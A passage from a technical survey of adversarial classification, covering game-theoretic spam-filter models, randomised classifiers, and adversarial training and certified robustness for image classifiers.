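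The equilibrium's predictions about who would alter their mail were sensible. On the provider's collection, Nash logistic regression predicted that senders would add about 23 words to each spam message and delete 31, but add or delete only about one word in each legitimate message. The game allows changes to legitimate mail, but legitimate senders have little reason to make them because the filter already tends to let their mail through.

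In practice, the defender also has to choose ρ_S, which sets how heavily the model penalizes senders for changing their mail. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it by checking which value worked best on the most recent training mail, but the choice made almost no difference to the results on that mail. They concluded that ρ_S is difficult to estimate without labelled examples of future mail or other knowledge of the senders. In their experiments, they fixed it at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash SVM.

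### The filter moves first

If spammers can probe a filter before they write their messages, a Stackelberg game is a more natural model. In Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 version, the defender solves

minimise over w: the maximum of D(w, x′) over all x′ in R(w),

where R(w) is the set of alterations x′ that minimise S(w, x′).

This is a bilevel program, an optimisation problem with another one inside it. To evaluate a filter, the defender must first work out how the senders would respond to it. If several responses are equally good for the senders, the defender prepares for the most harmful one, so the program is called pessimistic. The defender no longer needs a unique equilibrium or an ignorant opponent, but must still know the senders' costs and assume that the senders minimise them.

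Bilevel programs are NP-hard even when every function in them is linear. Much of the difficulty comes from constraints on what the senders may do. When a small change in the filter pushes the senders' best response to one of these constraints, the response can change abruptly, and gradient-based methods stop working. The general methods available in 2011 handled only small problems and did not always converge.

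Brückner and Scheffer avoided the difficulty by assuming that the feature space is unrestricted, so that every combination of feature values corresponds to some possible message. If M is also smooth and convex, the senders have exactly one best response in feature space. It is the point where a further small change would save as much in loss as it adds in price:

bᵢ M′(wᵀxᵢ′) w + (ρ_S / n)(xᵢ′ − xᵢ) = 0.

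Here M′ is the slope of M. Rearranging gives xᵢ′ = xᵢ + τᵢw for some number τᵢ, which means that the senders move each message straight along the filter's weights. They gain nothing by moving in any other direction, because this would cost money without changing the score. One number per message therefore describes the whole response, and the new score is wᵀxᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖². The bilevel program becomes a single constrained problem:

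minimise over w and all τᵢ: Σᵢ aᵢ L(wᵀxᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖², yᵢ) + (ρ_D / 2) ‖w‖²

subject to τᵢ + (n bᵢ / ρ_S) M′(wᵀxᵢ + τᵢ‖w‖²) = 0 for every i.

The problem is still not convex, so a standard solver may stop at a local optimum. The assumption about feature space is also false for most text. For example, the model lets senders give the word "prize" a count of -0.5, which is impossible in a real message.

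The solution is easiest to interpret when the senders' loss is the score itself. If all messages matter equally, τᵢ is −1/ρ_S for every message, and every score falls by κ = ‖w‖²/ρ_S. An SVM that allows for this requires spam to score at least 1 + κ before the attack, while legitimate mail only has to score below −(1 − κ). The defender thus leaves more room on the side the attack will come from, and this extra room shrinks to zero as the penalty for changing messages grows.

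Brückner and Scheffer ran this linear version, a logistic version and a worst-case version, in which the senders' loss is the opposite of the defender's. They again tested the filters on 20 blocks of later mail from each of the same four email collections. The table shows how often each filter was significantly better than another and how often it was significantly worse. The Nash filter in the table is the 2009 version.

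| Filter | Against SVM | Against logistic regression | Against worst-case Stackelberg | Against Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, logistic | 69–6 | 57–5 | 48–9 | 16–14 |
| Stackelberg, linear | 54–6 | 48–6 | 46–17 | 17–33 |
| Stackelberg, worst case | 50–8 | 29–0 | – | 2–57 |
| Nash logistic regression | 72–0 | 72–0 | 57–2 | – |

The logistic Stackelberg filter had more wins than losses against every rival, but its lead over the Nash filter was negligible. The Nash filter had a better record than the Stackelberg filter against the two ordinary methods, even though the Nash model assumes that spammers cannot probe filters, which real spammers can do. On this evidence, the order of moves matters less than the senders' aims. The worst-case filter did much worse than the other game-based filters, which supports the view that spammers do not try to do as much damage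 as possible.

Liu and Chawla in 2009, and Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton soon after, reversed the order, building Stackelberg games in which the attacker leads and the defender follows. Brückner and Scheffer object that the defender would then know how mail is going to change before choosing a filter, and so would face an ordinary learning problem. The objection is fair for a filter that stays fixed, but attacker-first games are closer to the situation of a defender who retrains after each wave of spam.

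### The best fixed rule for two words

The two-word filter shows what a defender can gain by committing to a rule. Suppose that spammers see the rule and can insert either word at negligible cost, but cannot delete anything. Of the 16 possible rules, these five are the most instructive:

| Rule | Accuracy if spammers alter nothing | Accuracy if spammers respond to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flag messages without "meeting" (the original filter) | 85% | 40% |
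| Flag everything except messages with only "meeting" | 81% | 72% |
| Flag messages with "prize" | 80% | 80% |
| Flag nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Flag messages with both words | 46% | 46% |

The best fixed rule is to flag every message that contains "prize". It catches 80% of spam and delivers 80% of innocent mail. Spammers gain nothing by inserting "meeting", because the rule ignores that word.

The "prize" rule works only if the defender sticks to it, even though the original filter would be five points more accurate while spammers don't change their messages. It also relies on spammers being less able to delete words than to insert them. If they could delete either word as easily as they insert it, any rule that delivered any messages would let all the spam through, and no fixed rule could be more than 50% accurate. Defenders who randomise their decisions have further options.

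### When the senders' payoffs are uncertain

All the games so far require the defender to know what the senders want. In *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013) dropped this requirement for regression, in which the learner predicts a number instead of a class. Their learner has only a prior (a probability distribution) over the parameters of the adversary's goal. They gave conditions under which this game has a unique equilibrium, and compared the resulting predictor with the Nash strategy, the minimax strategy and ordinary linear regression.

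In the notation of the spam games, the unknown parameters are the factors bᵢ, which measure how much the senders care about each message. The senders know their own factors, while the defender knows only the prior q. The senders' strategy is therefore a plan that specifies an alteration for every possible set of factors. In equilibrium, w minimises the defender's average cost over q, and the plan minimises the senders' cost for each set of factors separately. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, note that if q puts all its weight on a single set of factors, the equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Großhans and colleagues had proved uniqueness only for squared losses. Guo and colleagues extended the result to a wider class of smooth convex games, which can include the logistic loss, and gave algorithms with proofs of convergence.

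Adding a prior to the two-word problem shows how uncertainty can change the defender's choice. Suppose a share r of spammers can insert words and the rest send a fixed text. The original filter is then (85 − 45r)% accurate, while the "prize" rule is 80% accurate whatever r is. The original filter is therefore better only if r is below 1/9, or about 11%. A defender who is unsure of r can use its expected value, because the original filter's accuracy falls linearly with r.

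In this example, the spammers do not need to know what the defender believes about r, because they can see the rule. In the game of Großhans and colleagues, both sides move at once, so the senders have to predict the filter. The filter depends on q, so the senders must know q, and the defender must be able to count on their knowing it. As Guo and colleagues note, John Harsanyi's proof that finite Bayesian games have equilibria likewise assumes a common prior that is common knowledge. The defender can therefore be unsure of the senders' payoffs only if the senders know what the defender believes about those payoffs. The prior also covers only the factors bᵢ, so the defender must still know the form of the senders' loss and the penalty for changing their messages. Adversarial risk analysis drops the shared prior and uses only the defender's beliefs.

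### More realistic spammers and faster solutions

Recent work on Stackelberg prediction games has tried to relax the assumptions that made the 2011 problem solvable. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) allowed spammers to have several equally good responses. Their simulated spammer writes new messages by choosing how often each word appears. They trained filters on the 2,000 oldest of 68,338 emails and tested them on later years, then did the same with about 3.2 million genuine and fake Amazon reviews.

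On email, their filter was generally no better than ordinary logistic regression up to 2001, and often worse, but it did better in later years. From 2003 on, it beat Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg filter every year with at least one of the amounts of simulated spam tried. This comparison favors their filter, because a defender could not have known in advance which amount would work best. Adding simulated spam equal to 5% or 7.5% of the real spam in the training data worked best. With larger amounts, the training mail apparently stopped resembling anything real spammers would send.

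The same group then looked for a way to keep the simulated spam readable. In *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025), Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues used Google's language model BERT to turn each email into a list of numbers, and measured the similarity of two emails by the angle between their lists. In their example, a phishing email about a compromised account had a similarity of 0.992 to a reworded version with the same meaning and 0.735 to a string of random letters. The random letters evaded the filter more successfully, so an unrestricted simulated spammer would prefer them, even though they could never trick anyone into clicking a link. The new model therefore requires altered messages to stay above a minimum similarity to the originals.

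In tests on the email and review collections, this restriction mainly made training more reliable. Across 100 random starting points, the results varied much less than those of the unrestricted model, while the best results improved by a smaller amount. Of the three minimum similarities tested (0.9, 0.99 and 0.999), the loosest, 0.9, consistently gave the worst median performance. The right limit depends on how much real spammers are willing to change their messages, which is hard to estimate because defenders rarely have both the original and the altered version of a spam message.

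These models are hard to solve, and researchers are also working on better algorithms. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) applies a gradient method to a pessimistic spam game on four public email collections, the largest of which has 75,419 messages. A different approach is to simplify the game until it has an exact solution. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, study games in which both sides have squared losses. Each sender has a target score zᵢ and pays γ times the squared distance that the message moves. The best response then changes the score to

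(wᵀxᵢ + αzᵢ) / (1 + α), where α = ‖w‖² / γ.

After the sender changes the message, the filter's score is a weighted average of the original score and the sender's target. Larger filter weights or a smaller penalty for changing the message bring the score closer to the target. A change of variables found in 2022 turns the defender's problem into fitting a least-squares model whose coefficients must lie on a sphere. Although a sphere is not a convex set, algorithms can find the best solution overall to this problem, which the solver for the 2011 game was not guaranteed to do. Wei and colleagues alternate between a least-squares step that ignores the sphere and a step that moves the result back onto it. They report that this matches the accuracy of earlier methods in much less time, especially when there are many features and most of them are zero. The drawback for spam filtering is that a squared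 loss penalises the filter for giving obvious spam too high a score.

Faster solvers still require the senders' costs of changing their mail, which Brückner and colleagues could not estimate from past mail. Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change the data they are about. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats a Stackelberg game as a special case in which the followers' best response determines the distribution of data that each model will face. A defender who had deployed several filters could in principle use the mail that followed each one to estimate how the choice of filter affects this distribution, without assuming anything about the senders' costs. The defender would have to let some spam through in the process, as with retraining.

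## Classifiers that randomise their decisions

Spammers who know a filter's fixed rule can tell in advance whether an altered message will be delivered. A defender can take away that certainty by picking a rule at random for each message. In game theory, always making the same choice is a pure strategy, and drawing the choice from a probability distribution is a mixed strategy. The opponent may know the probabilities but not the result of each draw. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. A player who always shows heads will lose to anyone who notices, so both do best to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

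The cycle that Dalvi and colleagues found in spam filtering is an example, because each side's best fixed choice gives the other a reason to change. Every game with finitely many players and strategies has a Nash equilibrium if the players can use mixed strategies.

### Mixing two rules for two words

Suppose a spammer gains 1 from each delivered message and loses 0.3 for each word inserted. Spammers still cannot delete words, so the best fixed rule is still to flag every message with "prize", which is 80% accurate. The defender now applies this rule to a random 70% of messages and the original filter, which flags messages without "meeting", to the other 30%.

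| Message | Chance of being flagged | Spammer's expected gain if unaltered | Expected gain after inserting "meeting" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" only | 100% | 0 | 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 |
| neither word | 30% | 0.7 | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
| both words | 70% | 0.3 | – |
| "meeting" only | 0% | 1 | – |

Spammers neither gain nor lose by inserting "meeting", and inserting "prize" hurts them. If they leave their mail alone, the defender catches 83% of spam and delivers 80% of innocent mail, for an accuracy of 81.5%. But they might instead insert "meeting" in every message that lacks it, which would reduce accuracy to 68%. The defender can prevent this by using the "prize" rule 71% of the time. Any insertion then slightly hurts spammers, and accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points.

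The gain from randomising depends on the cost of altering a message. If inserting a word costs c, with c between 0 and 1, the best mix uses the original filter for a share c of messages and is (80 + 5c)% accurate. Randomising doesn't help when c is 0.

The benefit of randomising also depends on the defender committing to the mix before spammers act. If both sides choose at the same time, the 70/30 mix is part of a Nash equilibrium in which spammers insert "meeting" into one in nine of the messages that lack it. Spam and innocent mail are then equally likely to contain both words, and equally likely to contain neither, so the defender has no reason to prefer one rule to the other. Accuracy is 80%, the same as with the "prize" rule alone.

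### Thresholds on the attacker's reward

Dritsoula and colleagues worked out what such equilibria look like when there are many possible attacks. In their game, a visitor to a system is an attacker with probability p and otherwise a normal user. Normal users show behaviour v with a known probability P_N(v), while the attacker chooses v to earn a reward R(v). The payoffs are

attacker: R(v) − c_d if flagged, and R(v) if not;

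defender: −(attacker's payoff) − [(1 − p) / p] × c_fa × (share of normal users flagged).

Here c_d is the cost of detection to the attacker and c_fa is the cost of a false alarm to the defender. As in the 2004 game, the two sides' aims are not exact opposites because of false alarms.

Dritsoula and colleagues assume that the attacker keeps the reward even when caught. This suits a malicious app that makes money until the app store removes it, but they say it does not suit a spam filter that blocks messages before anyone reads them. They also assume that both sides know all the payoffs.

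With |V| possible behaviours there are 2^|V| classifiers, but the defender needs only |V| + 1 of them. These are the rules that flag every behaviour whose reward reaches some threshold, plus one that flags nothing. This is because the payoffs depend on the defender's mix of classifiers only through π(v), the probability that it flags behaviour v. The attacker will use several behaviours only if they all give the same payoff, so R(v) − c_d π(v) must be equal for all of them, and those with higher rewards must have a higher chance of detection. A mix of these threshold rules can produce any π that rises with the reward.

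The same reasoning gives the probabilities. Let r₁ < r₂ < … be the possible rewards. Only the rule with threshold rᵢ flags rᵢ but not rᵢ₋₁, so the defender must use it with probability

βᵢ = (rᵢ − rᵢ₋₁) / c_d.

For the defender to be willing to randomise over a behaviour, the expected benefit of catching attackers must equal the expected cost of false alarms, p α(v) c_d = (1 − p) P_N(v) c_fa, where α(v) is the probability that the attacker chooses v. This gives

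α(v) = [(1 − p) / p] × (c_fa / c_d) × P_N(v).

The attacker therefore imitates normal users, but only within the range of behaviour that rewards the attacker most. These formulas hold between the lowest and highest rewards in use, and the two endpoints must be treated separately.

Dritsoula and colleagues find every equilibrium by using the fact that false alarms do not depend on what the attacker does. Counting false alarms as a gain for the attacker would leave its best responses unchanged and make the game zero-sum, and linear programming can solve zero-sum games efficiently. In equilibrium, the defender uses every threshold from some starting point up to the highest reward, with the probabilities βᵢ, and gives any remaining probability either to the lowest threshold or to the rule that flags nothing. The algorithm tries both options for each starting point and keeps whichever candidate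 gives the defender the highest payoff. When candidates tie, it also includes their mixtures.

In one of their examples, a visitor can access a valuable server up to 100 times, and each access is worth 1 to an attacker. The number of accesses by a normal user follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 20. One visitor in five is an attacker. An attacker loses 120 if detected, and the defender loses 140 for each false alarm. The formulas imply that the attacker makes at least 23 accesses. The defender never flags a visitor with 23 or fewer accesses, flags one with 24 with probability 1/120, and adds 1/120 for each further access. Even a visitor with 100 accesses escapes 36% of the time, but this does the defender almost no harm because practically nobody, attacker or normal user, makes that many.

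The defender's equilibrium mix also maximises the payoff it is guaranteed whatever the attacker does. This partly answers Dalvi and colleagues' complaint that equilibrium strategies are little use against opponents who play badly, although the guarantee still requires the right values for rewards and costs. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) presents a later equilibrium model in which the defender also chooses at random among threshold classifiers.

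### Attackers who imitate the classifier

*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) considers an attacker who has to learn the defender's classifier from its decisions. It proves that if the defender can learn a classifier efficiently from examples, the attacker can efficiently learn a close copy, because the two face the same kind of learning problem. Randomising makes the copy less accurate. Suppose the defender uses classifier h₁ with probability p and h₂ otherwise, and the two classifiers disagree on a share Δ of inputs. The attacker's best copy is whichever classifier the defender uses more often, and it is wrong with probability Δ × min(p, 1 − p).

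In a targeted attack, the attacker crafts one input to get past one of the two classifiers. The attack always works if the defender happens to use that classifier, and works with probability 1 − Δ if it uses the other. Its chance of success is therefore

1 − Δ(1 − p) against h₁, and 1 − Δp against h₂.

The attacker targets the classifier that is used more often, so the defender should use each half the time, which limits the attacker's chance of success to 1 − Δ/2. This limit does not depend directly on the classifiers' accuracy, and high accuracy even hurts the defender, because two accurate classifiers rarely disagree. If each makes errors on 5% of inputs, they disagree on at most 10%, and a targeted attack succeeds at least 95% of the time. Vorobeychik and Li see this as a sign of how limited it is to consider only targeted attacks, not as a reason to use inaccurate classifiers.

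An indiscriminate attack affects a broad range of inputs. In the simplest version, an attack on classifier hᵢ causes errors on a share fᵢ of all inputs, whichever classifier the defender is using. If e₁ and e₂ are the classifiers' ordinary error rates, the total error rate is

fᵢ + (1 − fᵢ) × [p e₁ + (1 − p) e₂].

How often the defender uses each classifier affects only the last bracket, so the more accurate classifier is usually the best choice. But if the attacker always attacks the classifier used more often, and the more accurate one is much easier to attack, randomising equally between the two can be better because it can draw the attack towards the less accurate one.

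The answers are often all or nothing because errors change linearly with p until the attacker switches targets, so the optimum lies at an end of the range or at the switching point. That point need not be one half when the attacker has costs or limits. In the two-word filter example, an equal mix of the two rules would make inserting "meeting" worthwhile and reduce accuracy to 60%. Vorobeychik and Li assume that a targeted attack can defeat either classifier, but in this example insertion can defeat the original filter and not the "prize" rule.

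They also tested how well an attacker could copy spam filters trained on emails from the energy company Enron. They split the features into two sets, trained a filter on each and chose between the two filters at random. This made the filters considerably harder to copy when training data were scarce, but the advantage faded with more data, probably because they came to agree more often.

### Randomising neural networks

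Research on neural networks usually treats the attack as a zero-sum game in which the attacker may change each input by up to a fixed distance. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) add a small penalty for altering inputs and prove that the game then has no equilibrium in pure strategies. They also show that any single classifier does worse under attack than a suitable random mix of that classifier and a second one, chosen as the best reply to the attack on the first. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their mix of two networks was 55% accurate under attack, against 42% for a single network trained on altered images. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) later found that the mix was less accurate than the single network under an attack better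 suited to mixtures.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, let both sides randomise and prove that the game always has an approximate mixed equilibrium, in which the defender is as close to optimal as one likes. The main condition is that the loss is bounded and never jumps upwards just beside a point. The ordinary count of errors meets this condition if a tie between classes counts as an error. An exact equilibrium exists if the defender chooses among finitely many classifiers, or if the set of possible network weights is compact (closed and bounded) and the loss varies continuously with the weights. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, mixtures were just over 1% more accurate under attack than a single network, but training two networks this way took about four times as long.

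Their simplest example has one class at 0 on a line and the other split equally between −1 and 1. An attacker who can move points by 1 can make either of two linear classifiers wrong every time, but choosing between them at random with equal probability lowers the error rate to 75%. A classifier that always names the same class would have an error rate of 50%, so the random choice is an improvement only for a defender restricted to those two classifiers.

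This turns out to be a general point. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, show that

error rate of a mix under attack = average error rate of its members under attack − average matching-penny gap.

The gap for an input is the total probability of the classifiers that the attacker could fool with separate alterations, minus the largest total probability of classifiers that a single alteration could fool at once. Mixing beats the best single classifier only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the classifiers' average error rate and the best classifier's error rate.

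With two classes, however, they prove that for any random classifier, some fixed classifier does at least as well. Each threshold defines a fixed rule that flags an input when the random classifier's probability of flagging it exceeds that threshold. The random classifier's error rate under attack is the average of these rules' error rates over all thresholds, so at least one rule must do as well. The proof assumes that the attacker incurs no penalty for alterations within the limit, so it does not contradict Pinot and colleagues' result or the 81.5% accuracy of the two-word filter. A fixed rule that performs as well as the random classifier may also be too complex for the defender to train.

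Randomising can help more when there are three or more classes. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs data for which randomising significantly lowers the best achievable error rate, even when the attacker faces no penalty for altering inputs. Training methods have also improved. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) reports that mixtures trained with its new method withstand strong attacks across several network designs.

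### Repeated attempts and inconsistent decisions

Most of these results are about average errors, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. Suppose that spammers can send a second copy of each message for free and that the two-word filter makes a new draw for each copy. If a spammer inserts "meeting" into a message with only "prize", there is now a 51% chance that at least one copy gets through, which more than covers the cost of 0.3. The filter stops both copies of only 41% of spam messages, while the fixed "prize" rule would stop both copies of 80%.

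Random decisions are also hard to justify to the people they affect. The filter blocks an innocent message with both words 70% of the time, and no difference between these messages determines which ones it blocks. An engineer who runs a disputed message through the filter again may get a different result.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) argues that critical decisions should always give the same input the same label. It proposes drawing the random numbers in advance and taking a majority vote over the resulting labels. This can work for image classifiers that add random noise to their inputs, as in randomised smoothing, where the noise is meant to make the vote stable rather than to surprise the attacker. In the two-word filter, a vote over many draws would always flag messages with both words and never flag those with neither, which is the "prize" rule.

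The defender could instead compute each draw from the text of the message and a secret key. Identical copies would then get the same decision, and anyone with the key could reproduce it, but a spammer could get a new draw by changing a comma.

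## Image classifiers trained and certified against the worst case

A defender who cannot rely on surprise can look for a fixed classifier that no permitted alteration will fool. Most research on defending image classifiers has taken this approach since the mid-2010s, when researchers found that changes too small for people to notice could make accurate neural networks mislabel photographs. The defender specifies which alterations an attacker can make and prepares for the most harmful one, without assuming anything about what attackers want, believe or spend.

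### The perturbation set

The possible alterations form the perturbation set. For images, this is usually a ball containing every image within a distance ε of the original. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any pixel value, the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the most common tests allow an ℓ∞ change of up to 8 on CIFAR-10 and up to 4 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers write these limits as 8/255 and 4/255.

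In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) model an attacker who maximises the classifier's loss minus the cost of the alteration, much as Dalvi and colleagues' spammer weighs the gain from delivery against the cost of disguise. They treat the ball as a special case in which the cost is zero for alterations inside it and infinite for all others.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard training objective. For a network with weights θ, loss L and perturbation set S, the defender solves

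minimise over θ: the expected value of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation by training the classifier. The game is zero-sum because the attacker's gain is defined as the defender's loss. The attacker can alter inputs of every class, whereas the spammers in the earlier models could alter only spam.

Mądry and colleagues trace this kind of objective back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on minimising the maximum risk in the 1930s and 1940s. It was applied to classification well before neural networks became dominant. In *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002) assumed that the defender knows only the mean and covariance of each class, and minimised the highest error rate that any matching distribution could produce. If two classes have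 means four units apart on a line and a standard deviation of one, a boundary halfway between them guarantees an error rate of at most 20%. If both classes are normally distributed, the actual error rate is about 2%. In *Robust Classification with Interval Data*, El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis (2003) assumed that the defender knows only an interval containing each feature value, and minimised the worst-case loss over those intervals. The adversary in these papers represented ignorance or measurement error, but the same mathematics applies to a real attacker.

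For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. If every feature can change by at most ε, the attacker can move the score towards the wrong class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training against the worst case therefore leaves extra room of that size around the boundary. Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg filter also leaves extra room, but only on the side where they expect spam. Neural networks have no such formula, so the defender must search for the worst alteration.

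### Projected gradient descent

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from a random point in the ball around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Move any value that has left the ball back to its edge, and return to step 2.

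In symbols, with Π for the move back into the ball,

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) ].

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 and α to 2 and took seven steps during training. If a pixel with an original value of 100 starts at 103 and keeps moving up, it goes to 105, 107 and then 108, because 109 is more than ε from 100.

Adversarial training runs PGD on each batch of images and then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. Danskin's theorem supports this procedure because it implies that the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst alteration, if the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

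"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" also tested whether PGD gets close to the maximum loss. From 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, PGD reached many different local maxima, nearly all with similar losses. The paper conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better. Training against a single large step instead of PGD worked poorly, because the networks learned to resist only that step. Training against PGD also required a large enough network, since small ones ended up giving every image the same label.

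Their large network for CIFAR-10 was 95.2% accurate after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it was 87.3% accurate on clean images and 45.8% accurate under a 20-step PGD attack. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, the adversarially trained network was 98.8% accurate on clean images and 89.3% accurate under a PGD attack that could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range.

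### Why many defences failed

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack. If the attack misses the worst alteration, the measured accuracy is too high. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year appeared robust because the attacks used to test them missed harmful alterations. The defences used rounding, randomness or long chains of computation, which made gradients useless to the attacker but left the harmful alterations in place. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

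They used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. If one layer blocks the gradient, for instance, the attacker can replace that layer with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. Researchers proposing defences then began to test them with adaptive attacks, but in 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences that had been tested this way.

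AutoAttack, a standard suite released in 2020, made weak tests of defences easier to spot. It combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, one looks for the smallest alteration that changes the label, and one tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients. An image counts as correctly labelled only if none of the four attacks makes the classifier mislabel it. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defences with AutoAttack and corrects the score when someone finds a stronger attack. It generally excludes defences that block gradients, use randomness or solve an optimisation problem for each input, unless they come with proofs.

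Four published defences on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard are between 89% and 94% accurate on clean images and at most 1.35% accurate under attack. By contrast, RobustBench lists Mądry and colleagues' defence at 44.04%, less than two points below the figure they published in 2017. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, which removes small variations in a network's internal features, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack reduced its accuracy to 73.10%.

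AutoAttack is less useful for comparing networks trained without adversarial training. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that it reduced the accuracy of almost all such networks to below 10%, and used weaker attacks to distinguish between them.

### The best results so far

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones and noted that the most recent entry dated from 2024. Some results outside the leaderboard are better. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on CIFAR-10 and 50 million synthetic images. For ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a billion-parameter network on more than a billion images. To reduce the computation, they started with small images and two-step attacks and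 switched to larger images and three-step attacks near the end.

| Test | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary network on RobustBench | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best on RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best on the leaderboard, from Bunzel | 78.80% | 62.12% |
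| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The best ordinary models in Bunzel's comparison are 99.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. The leaderboard's best ImageNet model uses MeanSparse, so an adaptive attack might lower its score as well.

All of these robust accuracies depend on the attacks that researchers have tried. A defender who wants a guarantee needs a proof.

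### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to get one for almost any classifier. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. The noise in each pixel is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability of the most common label and p_B an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. No alteration with an ℓ2 length below

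R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice the defender usually sets p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof considers the classifier that an alteration would harm most, given p_A. Its decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the alteration, so an alteration of length d lowers the probability of the top label from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). This probability stays above one half as long as d is less than σ Φ⁻¹(p_A), and it falls no further for any other classifier with the same p_A.

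To certify an image, the defender first runs a small sample, such as 100 noisy copies, to guess the top label. A much larger sample then gives a lower confidence bound for p_A, and the defender abstains if the bound is not above one half. Suppose σ is 0.5, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and 99,000 of 100,000 copies get the same label. With 99.9% confidence, p_A is at least 98.9%, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. An attacker could change one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1 and stay within this radius. If the attacker instead spread the change evenly over an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each colour value could change by less than 1 on the scale from 0 to 255.

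This procedure cannot certify predictions against all the changes allowed in the usual ImageNet test. A change of 4/255 in every value has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1, but the certified radius in this example is about 1.9 even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label. More noise would increase the radius but also make the pictures harder to classify.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for alterations with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.5. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise before classification. Wang and colleagues' network is 70.4% accurate under AutoAttack at four times that distance, but has no proof. RobustBench lists one model with a proof for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Its accuracy is 44.73% on clean images and provably at least 32.24% under any attack within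 that limit. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so a better proof could raise the certified figure by at most 0.4 percentage points, and any larger gain would require a more robust classifier.

Other methods limit how fast the network's scores can change as the input changes, instead of using random noise. If no score can change by more than K per unit of distance, and the top label's score exceeds the next-highest by m, no alteration shorter than m/(2K) can change the label. *LipShiFT* (2025) applies this idea to a transformer, but reports that its models do not yet match the best certified networks, which are convolutional.

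### Whether small balls describe real attackers

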